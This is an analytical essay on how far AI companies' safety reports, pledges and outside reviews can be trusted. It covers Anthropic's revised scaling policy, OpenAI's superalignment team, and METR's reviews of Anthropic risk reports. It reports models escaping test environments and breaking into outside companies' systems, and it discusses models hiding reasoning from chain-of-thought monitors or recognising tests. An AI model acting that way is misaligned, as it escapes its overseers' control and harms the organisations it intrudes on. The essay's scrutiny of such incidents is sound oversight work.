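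Spence's kind of signal also depends on readers knowing how its cost differs between careful and careless companies. In his 1977 model, customers know how warranties relate to quality from observing a market with many sellers. Only a few companies build frontier AI, and none has a long enough record to show which costly signals go with safe models. A rich company may also afford a signal that a poorer, more careful one can't.

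### When a company reports bad news about itself

In the example with the weaker checks, 5% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones fail to get a "low risk" report. A reader who started with a 50% estimate that the model is safe should lower it to 20% after an unfavorable report. A favorable report raised that estimate by only four points, so a company's unfavorable reports can be quite informative even when its favorable ones are nearly worthless as evidence. Courts and historians give extra weight to admissions against interest for much the same reason. Wolitzky mentions a related idea from cheap-talk theory, that a speaker known to exaggerate upward should be able to "confess" credibly to being the lowest type.

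But an admission has to be against the company's interest, and with AI that is often unclear. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and it restricted access to the model. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". The announcement was both a warning and a demonstration of what Anthropic could build, so Anthropic could have gained from it even if every word was accurate.

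Ding's model helps separate these motives. If a laboratory's only gain from a warning is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, issuing one shows that it expects the warning to reduce the danger, even though a rival may speed up. Outside rewards, such as a subsidy, weaken that inference because a laboratory might then issue a warning that increased the danger overall. Sales and prestige could have the same effect.

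A company's admission is more credible when no audience would reward the company for making it. Investors and security firms may be impressed that a model can break into computers, but hardly anyone would be impressed that a company ran a biology test with the wrong settings, left out several runs, or took days to notice that an agent had escaped. Readers have good reason to believe admissions like these. They have less reason to assume the company has admitted everything, since a small confession can make the rest of a report look more candid than it is.

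### What readers can do with a weak report

Even a poor safety report gives critics specific claims to challenge. OpenAI's o3 report gave scores from a virology test, so when SecureBio published results from the harder version of that test, readers could see what the report's comparison had missed. If OpenAI had written only that o3 posed no new biological risk, critics would have had much less to correct.

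Reports also become more useful as readers can compare them with what happened. Suppose a company publishes reports on twenty models, each giving a 1% chance of a serious security incident, and three of the models then have one. If the company's estimates were right and the incidents were independent, the chance of three or more would be about one in a thousand, so readers would have strong grounds for distrusting its next estimate. If the company had described each risk only as "low", it could argue that the incidents didn't contradict its reports.

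Companies know that readers may later compare a safety report with what actually happened, and this can make them more careful when they write it. This works best for failures that are frequent and visible. Readers can't use a track record to check a claim that the chance of human extinction is below one in a million, but they can check some of the predictions behind it, such as whether a monitoring system catches the attacks it is supposed to catch.

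Critics can also weaken the incentive to publish. Unravelling works only if readers judge a missing report more harshly than a disappointing one. If critics attack the company with the detailed report and ignore the one that published nothing, both companies will learn that it is safer not to publish. Outsiders have found flaws mostly in the reports of AI companies that published enough to criticize, so those flaws are poor evidence that these companies are worse than the others.

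## Have the companies kept their commitments?

Readers who can't check a safety report can still check whether the company keeps its promises, but a kept promise is much stronger evidence that a company takes safety seriously if it was expensive to keep. Suppose serious companies keep all of their free promises and 80% of their expensive ones, while other companies keep 95% of their free promises and 20% of their expensive ones. One kept expensive promise then multiplies the odds that a company is serious by four. If promises are independent, it would take about 27 kept free promises to do the same.

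Published scorecards are a useful start, but they mostly count easy and difficult promises equally. Cases in which keeping a promise required a company to give something up are more informative.

### Three scorecards

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft, sharing information about risks and reporting publicly on what models can and can't do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described.

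The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13%. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, since a list of capabilities also serves as advertising. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology and its limitations, and 11 of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights.

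A score of zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise, because only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company could guard its model weights well, keep the details secret for good security reasons and still score zero. Other scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and sound, although only eight of the 16 made models that produce them.

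Small differences between companies' scores, such as the one-indicator gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, mean little. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator and disagreed about a quarter of the time, before the whole team settled on a final score. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed the companies' behavior, because a company may have been doing the same things before it signed.

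The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how open companies are, not whether they keep their commitments. It scores them out of 100 on how much they publish about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Part of the fall comes from changes in the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the new edition added indicators, raised the bar on several old ones and covered 13 companies, four of which (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were new to the index. If the four newcomers had averaged 20 and the other nine companies 50, for example, the overall average would have been about 41. The established companies' scores could therefore have fallen by much less than the 17-point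 drop in the average.

Comparisons within the 2025 edition are safer, because all 13 companies faced the same questions. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that these companies share a reason to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on their overall safety practices. Seven outside experts assessed them in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Elon Musk's xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed. No company scored above D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

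The overall grade is an average of the grades in the six areas, so Anthropic's B+ for sharing information helps offset its D+ for existential safety. The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it and has to assume their official reports are truthful. When a company publishes little, the graders can't easily tell whether its practices are poor or just undisclosed.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) raises another concern, that the institute campaigns on catastrophic AI risk and several of its graders share its worries. Such graders may mark every company down, which would affect the grades more than the ranking. Mistral objects to the ranking itself, and told Axios that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls.

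The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to a danger threshold. Anyone can check this, without relying on anyone's grading, by comparing old and new versions of the companies' safety frameworks.

### Promises that met a cost

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and never gave it close to 20%. OpenAI said it was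 spreading the team's members across its research groups to help it meet its safety goals, but this doesn't explain the reported shortage of computing power.

The promise set no yearly schedule, so OpenAI could have said that most of the computing power would come later. The promise should also have become easier to keep as OpenAI's computing power grew. If the total had doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been only 2.5% of the total by 2026. Outsiders had no usage figures to check, so the evidence that OpenAI fell short comes from people who worked there or knew the team. OpenAI could have answered these claims by publishing the figures.

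Whether Google kept its commitment depends on what counts as a "release". It had promised the White House a public report on every significant new model it released. In March 2025 it opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public without one, and published a short model card, Google's term for a system card, about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental, that it would provide full documentation when the model became generally available, and that it had already tested the model for safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a similar pledge from the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honoring its public commitments.

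Waiting for the card would have delayed Google's release by about three weeks in a close race. The model's dangers were the same whether Google called the release experimental or general, so that distinction is a weak answer to the complaint. But the card followed soon after the release, and Reed and colleagues later found Google's documentation for this model among the more detailed of that spring. Google's lapse was therefore mainly one of timing, but it mattered because critics couldn't examine the safety case before people were using the model.

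### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023. The company described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would stop if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Anthropic removed the pledge on February 24, 2026.

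The replacement policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against chemical and biological weapons. But it moved a stricter standard, meant to stop foreign governments from stealing its models, to the recommendations. It also promised regular risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of public but non-binding goals.

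Anthropic (2026) said that danger thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It added that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety rules, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Williams and Freund report another argument, that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

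The argument about competitors follows the logic of the cooperation game described by Askell and her co-authors, and it may well be correct, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the pledge. The company says it recognized in 2023 that some later safeguards might be beyond any single company, and hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed those safeguards. So outsiders who read the pledge as unconditional expected more than Anthropic was sure it could deliver alone.

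Anthropic changed the policy before its pledge to pause had forced it to stop anything. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes the problem of pausing while less careful rivals continue, and says this "has not yet arisen". The company therefore never refused a pause that its own rules required. But it removed the rule when it thought such a conflict was becoming likely, which is useful evidence about how it treats promises that are about to become hard to keep.

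Many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word, according to the commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Williams and Freund were fairly negative about the new policy at first but became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. But they also point out that releasing a model in breach of a public pledge would have attracted scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while a risk report that admits the danger is too high and defends the release anyway would probably cause less trouble. The new policy probably describes what Anthropic will do more accurately, but restrains the company less.

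The policy had been disputed before. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that Anthropic may have abandoned one of its earliest promises when it released Claude 4 Opus in May 2025. The promise was to define its next tier of safety measures before it had models that needed the tier below. Anthropic disclosed the change to the policy in a marked-up copy linked from its web page of past versions, but the page itself didn't highlight the change, so few readers would have found it.

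### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Anthropic's earlier pledge was never quite as firm as it sounded, because Williams and Freund found an "escape clause" in a footnote. The 2023 version of the clause let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The October 2024 version let it do so whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to regulate.

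OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025, reasoning that a rival's unprotected model would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's safeguards could reduce it. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. One of the Future of Life Institute's graders objected that under such clauses "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". The institute thinks this encourages a race to the bottom.

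A clause that ties a company's safeguards to its rivals' weakens its promise more when the companies start with weak safeguards. Each can then wait forever for the other to strengthen first, whereas companies that start with strong safeguards have no reason to be the first to relax them. Williams and Freund show that Anthropic moved toward the weaker starting point in February 2026. It used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals fell short. For future models, it now starts from a lower level and will adopt the stronger safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead. It partly made up for this by promising a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguards that cost about the same.

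These clauses should also require an outside body to confirm that a rival's safeguards are poor before a company relaxes its own. A company that wants to relax its safeguards has an incentive to believe this about a rival, and usually can't see enough of the rival's work to be sure. Outside confirmation would make the clauses much harder to abuse.

### Pauses that went ahead

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of a pause, but only if other well-funded companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on August 18 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI paused alone, for a planned two weeks, and stopped only part of its training.

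On September 20 another research model escaped from a restricted training environment. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the escape to a second pause and reports that a kill switch failed. OpenAI disclosed the escape and the pause on September 25, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The company had stopped training its newest models, evaluating them and running them with tools. Its monitoring system had raised an alarm within 15 minutes, which reached human reviewers three minutes later. OpenAI said it would abandon the affected training run and start a new one. The pause ended on October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

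Eleven days without frontier training is a real setback while rivals keep working. The setback was limited, though, because ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services for developers kept running. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since another escape could have brought lawsuits and harsher rules. The pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will halt work after a failure it can see, but weaker evidence that it would halt because a failure was forecast. The second escape also came about a month after the first pause began, so OpenAI's willingness to stop had not yet made its containment reliable.

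Anthropic announced a delay of its own on November 30. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company pushed back training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI act as people intend), and was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had triggered the decision. If so, the delay is better evidence of caution than one made in response to an accident.

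It is harder to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which would be a gain of about $105 billion at the valuation of its public offering. The delay may not have caused the rise, because rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking had spread over the weekend. Outsiders also don't know when the training would otherwise have started, so they can't confirm that Anthropic lost six weeks.

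News reports differed on what Anthropic had delayed. Nolan describes a delay to training, whereas Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports a pause in the general release of new advanced models. A company that pauses only releases can keep training and use the unreleased model to help build the next one.

Amodei's accompanying proposals include a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help develop its successor. For now, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself, which is more than any law requires of it but much less than Amodei thinks the industry needs.

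### Break-ins that the companies disclosed

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered real organizations' systems during tests. The White House commitments included a general promise to share information about dangerous capabilities, but set no deadline or penalty. The public might have learned about some of these events anyway.

Whether a company kept its commitments is clearest in Anthropic's case. In July and August, it reviewed records of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three incidents. The Beijing newspaper reports that two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident by September 9, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. British government testers reported a separate incident. CNN reported Meta's incident in August, and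 The Indian Express reported Google's in September.

| Company | What it disclosed or confirmed | When | Would an outsider have found it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face | Incident in July | Probably, since Hugging Face has its own records and technical staff, but it might not have known whose agents they were |
| Anthropic | Claude models entered outside systems in four incidents | July 30 to September 9 | Not in every case, because two affected companies had noticed nothing |
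| Meta | A model entered another company's systems | August | Unclear |
| Google | Gemini entered three companies' systems | September | Unclear |
| OpenAI | A research model escaped a restricted training environment | September 25, five days after the escape | Very unlikely, because OpenAI's own monitoring caught it |

Anthropic's search is the strongest evidence of honesty here. The company searched 141,000 records that nobody outside could have read, found failures of its own and told people who hadn't known they were victims. This embarrassed the company and took staff time. The Beijing newspaper reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and suspended non-essential training.

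Self-interest may have played a part in Anthropic's first disclosure. It came in the same month as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, when customers and regulators had good reason to ask whether other companies' models had done the same. If a victim had later traced an attack to Claude, that could have damaged Anthropic far more than a voluntary admission. Meta's and Google's incidents then became public within weeks, as the theory of unravelling would predict. This order of events suggests that one disclosure led to the next, but doesn't prove it.

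Other companies' models may also have broken into systems, so these four companies shouldn't be singled out for it. A company that has reported nothing may have had no incidents, may not have searched its records, or may be keeping quiet. Two of the victims of Anthropic's models noticed nothing, so a lack of complaints doesn't show which explanation is right. Outsiders also can't be sure that the four companies have disclosed everything unless someone independent examines their test records.

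### Promises that someone else could score

One goal in Anthropic's safety roadmap was to build, by January 1, 2027, a method for finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards. The method had to work at least as well as all the outsiders in the company's reward program combined. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reports reaching the goal on October 6, after comparing its automated system with reward programs it ran between April and September. The goal's deadline and measurable standard give critics a specific claim to dispute, but Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

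Other goals require less. Anthropic (2026) counts its goal of launching "moonshot" security projects as complete because it chose two projects and began work on them. That is what it had promised, but it doesn't show whether the company's models are harder to steal. Some of OpenAI's intentions are even vaguer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing a frontier training run. It calls full safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk, an "aspirational north star", which sets no deadline for producing them.

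Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state precisely what a company will do and what evidence would show it has done so. They also suggest matching each commitment to companies that can carry it out, and publishing a progress report after a set period, such as six months. Someone other than the company should do the scoring, with access to evidence that can't be published for safety or security reasons.

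The scorer should also keep a record of withdrawn promises. Suppose a company makes ten promises, keeps eight and deletes the two hardest before they fall due. It would score 100% against its current policy but 80% against its original promises. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and publishes marked-up copies showing the changes, so an outsider could keep such a record of its promises.

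The disputed promises of the past three years would have been much easier to judge if outsiders could have checked their terms. OpenAI could have promised its superalignment team a set amount of computing power each quarter, confirmed by an auditor. Google could have promised to publish each model's safety report before any member of the public used the model. Anthropic could have named an outside reviewer whose finding would stop training and who would decide when it could resume.

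Some commitments will be tested within weeks. Anthropic plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Anyone will be able to see whether it appears on time. Anthropic has also said that it may extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Outsiders could judge that decision much better if Anthropic published beforehand what progress would satisfy it.

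## What reviewers found when they saw the private evidence

Someone who has seen a company's internal evidence can check whether its public safety report leaves out anything important. METR, the nonprofit that evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, lists on its *Updates* page five such reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. For each one, Anthropic showed METR material that it withheld from the public.

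### The pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself and that contribute to a later catastrophe. One example is hiding a flaw in code to help a future dangerous model. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It said that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

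METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR checked this argument. Its staff read the unredacted report, a critique by a team inside Anthropic, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below its danger threshold for acting autonomously. They also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it knew of no unusual reason to distrust the model's test results.

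A follow-up question from METR led Anthropic to revise a claim about its own training. Safety staff look for signs of bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalizes suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing it down while still acting on it. Anthropic first told METR that it had applied negligible pressure to the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report before publishing it. The company had apparently been wrong about its own training until the review prompted it to check.

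An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The final version listed 3 and 9, and some of those were new, so more than half of the original 23 were gone. METR agreed that the risk was low and judged none of the remaining problems serious enough to change that conclusion. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing down any reasoning, and that Anthropic's tests might not reveal this, though METR thought it unlikely.

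METR also compared the public and private versions and found the redactions small and reasonable on balance. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters its training data. One redaction hid information about how much more capable Opus 4 could be than an earlier model, which METR considered important to the argument. METR asked for a summary, and Anthropic added one to the public report.

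These checks depended heavily on Anthropic's cooperation. METR wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to test whether their accounts matched, but had done only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but couldn't verify Anthropic's estimates of the computing power behind its models. METR said at the time that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". The review is therefore good evidence that Anthropic hadn't made a large honest mistake, and much weaker evidence that it hadn't lied.

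### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

In March 2026, METR published reviews of two successive versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2026), which covers the first version, found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR found the risk low but worried about misbehavior going undetected and about the model recognizing when it was being tested, which would make its good behavior in tests less informative.

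METR was much more critical in May, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. The section argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the argument relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including a survey of 16 staff who used the model.

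METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR had found in earlier research that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as negative.

The small sample mattered more than the miscount. If one in six employees believed that the model could do a researcher's job, a random sample of 16 would have a 5.4% chance of including no one who believed this, compared with 6.5% for a sample of 15. But the error favored Anthropic's conclusion, and a reader who had only the published summary could hardly have found it.

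METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It based its agreement that the risk was very low on other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. METR had run its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. Anthropic's conclusion was right, but the report hadn't given readers adequate grounds to accept it.

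METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could substantially speed up AI research while people still did part of the work.

### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic addressed this possibility in its next risk report, in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

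In the private version of its report, Anthropic was less certain that the acceleration was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

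Anthropic's public sentence was accurate if its central estimate was right. A reader who treated it like Grossman's box of apples would have correctly assumed that "not yet by a factor of 2" meant just under two. Most readers are less suspicious, and even this reader wouldn't have known that Anthropic thought it might already have passed two.

The number matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at 2. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold if two conditions hold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in its models at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and it must be plausible that AI's own work explains the difference, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power. Because expected progress counts, an indicator at 1.97 doesn't show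 that the company was below the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public report had therefore given readers a poor idea of how close Anthropic was to that threshold, even though it described the immediate danger fairly well.

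Cotra quotes a stock-market filing from the same week, in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The timing doesn't show that METR persuaded it. Anthropic also didn't concede that METR was right about July, because it based the statement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. An outsider would need to see Anthropic's internal forecasts to find out when it first expected to pass the threshold.

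### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had meanwhile studied the acceleration itself, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The study ran from August 12 to October 29 and required the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time METR staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. It saw scores for unreleased models but, according to Brinsa, neither asked for nor received access to try those models.

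Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark tests into a single score. The estimates of the speed-up vary widely:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
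| --- | --- |
| METR's overall judgment, which also uses evidence it couldn't publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, with other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The index with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the last figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. Progress on tests with clear answers may also carry over only partly to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to try next.

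METR was confident that faster growth in computing power hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, with substantial uncertainty. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed on this. One researcher said colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

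Midway through METR's review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR hadn't reached any conclusion on this, so we can't infer from the cancellation that the result would have embarrassed Anthropic. But the check would have covered the kind of figure that outsiders lacked when OpenAI's superalignment team said it was short of computing power.

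### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material was confidential and "could accelerate other AI developers".

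METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence it couldn't discuss includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of bottlenecks that might slow further progress. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

Publishing this evidence could prompt rivals to speed up, as in Ding's model of safety warnings. Keeping it secret also protects Anthropic's lead, so the company, like Baier's shopkeeper, has reason to do the same thing whether it acts from good will or for profit. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety framework, granted that outsiders would find it harder to check METR's work without the missing details, but said that the details had commercial value and could help other laboratories speed up.

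In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had the right to veto that review but removed nothing from it. However, the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they probably had far fewer trade secrets to disclose.

### Corrections, and conclusions that readers can't check

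This record can be read as evidence that outside review works. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct a claim about its training, and METR caught the miscounted survey answer and objected to a public sentence that gave readers too little information. The November assessment also gave the public new evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the scores of released models alone could be explained by a single jump followed by a return to the old rate of progress. Scores for unreleased models, which METR could include, made that explanation much less plausible. He adds that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, so the private evidence seems to have changed the minds of people who already followed the subject closely.

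The less favorable reading is that the public still got conclusions without the evidence for them, though this is truer of some conclusions than of others. Readers can see the index scores behind the claim that progress has roughly doubled, and can argue about the method. They can't assess the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up in the same way because, as Cotra notes, Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing it. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the project or see the unredacted report. Anthropic's threshold depends on the cause as well as the speed, so outsiders can't fully check whether the company has crossed it.

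Secrecy would matter less if evaluators had settled methods, as financial auditors largely do. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of losing control of AI is too young to have them. Companies don't make standardized claims that an evaluator could confirm or reject, and nobody has an agreed way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, so experts need to see and criticize each other's evidence. The November assessment supports her argument. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so another team with the same records might have reached a different figure.

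In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or is commercially sensitive. As a compromise, it gives evaluators deep access and has them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Three weeks after the announcement, METR published an assessment with most of its best evidence missing. METR had begun the work in August, before Anthropic promised evaluators more freedom, so later assessments will be a better test of the compromise.

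The reviews probably make Anthropic's reports more reliable, mainly by catching honest mistakes, but they are less useful where the public most needs them. The 2025 redactions covered a few technical details, but the November 2026 redactions covered most of the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development. That evidence is commercially valuable for the same reason that it is alarming. The 2025 review suggests a partial remedy, since Anthropic was willing to publish a summary of a redacted detail once METR explained why it mattered.

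Timing limits the reviews too. METR published its criticism of the August report's claim about research speed almost twelve weeks after the report came out. If Anthropic's models are improving at twice the old rate, they made as much progress in that time as they used to make in nearly six months. Although a review this late can correct the record, it can't influence the decisions the report was meant to justify.

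### Why the company that opens its doors looks worse

All five risk-report reviews on METR's list are about Anthropic. The page includes other work on OpenAI, but no review of a risk report from OpenAI, Google or Meta. This creates a selection effect in which the companies that let reviewers in receive most of the documented criticism.

Suppose two companies each make ten mistakes in their safety reports. One lets a reviewer compare its reports with its private records, and the reviewer finds six of the mistakes. The other publishes less and gives no reviewer access to its records, and journalists find one of its mistakes. The first company then appears six times as careless, although both made ten mistakes. METR could find the missing survey answer only because Anthropic had run a survey, relied on it in a report and shown METR non-public material.

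METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw chains of thought, and answered questions about the model's abilities and how the company used and monitored AI. METR then wrote a private report for each company. In April the companies could redact specific claims, and METR used the material they approved to write the public report on the industry.

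Any company could also have left at any point without METR telling the public. This made it safer to join, which may help explain why four competitors agreed. But readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew after seeing its private report. A company's absence isn't necessarily bad news, because it may never have been invited. A missing criticism doesn't show that METR found nothing to criticize, since the company may have removed it.

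In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz allowed for the selection effect when he read the August document. He found some of it alarming, but he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected Anthropic to disclose them all, so his opinion of the company improved somewhat, on the assumption that it wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". METR's later findings partly test that assumption. The private version contained a more worrying sentence about research speed, but METR still agreed that the risk was low.

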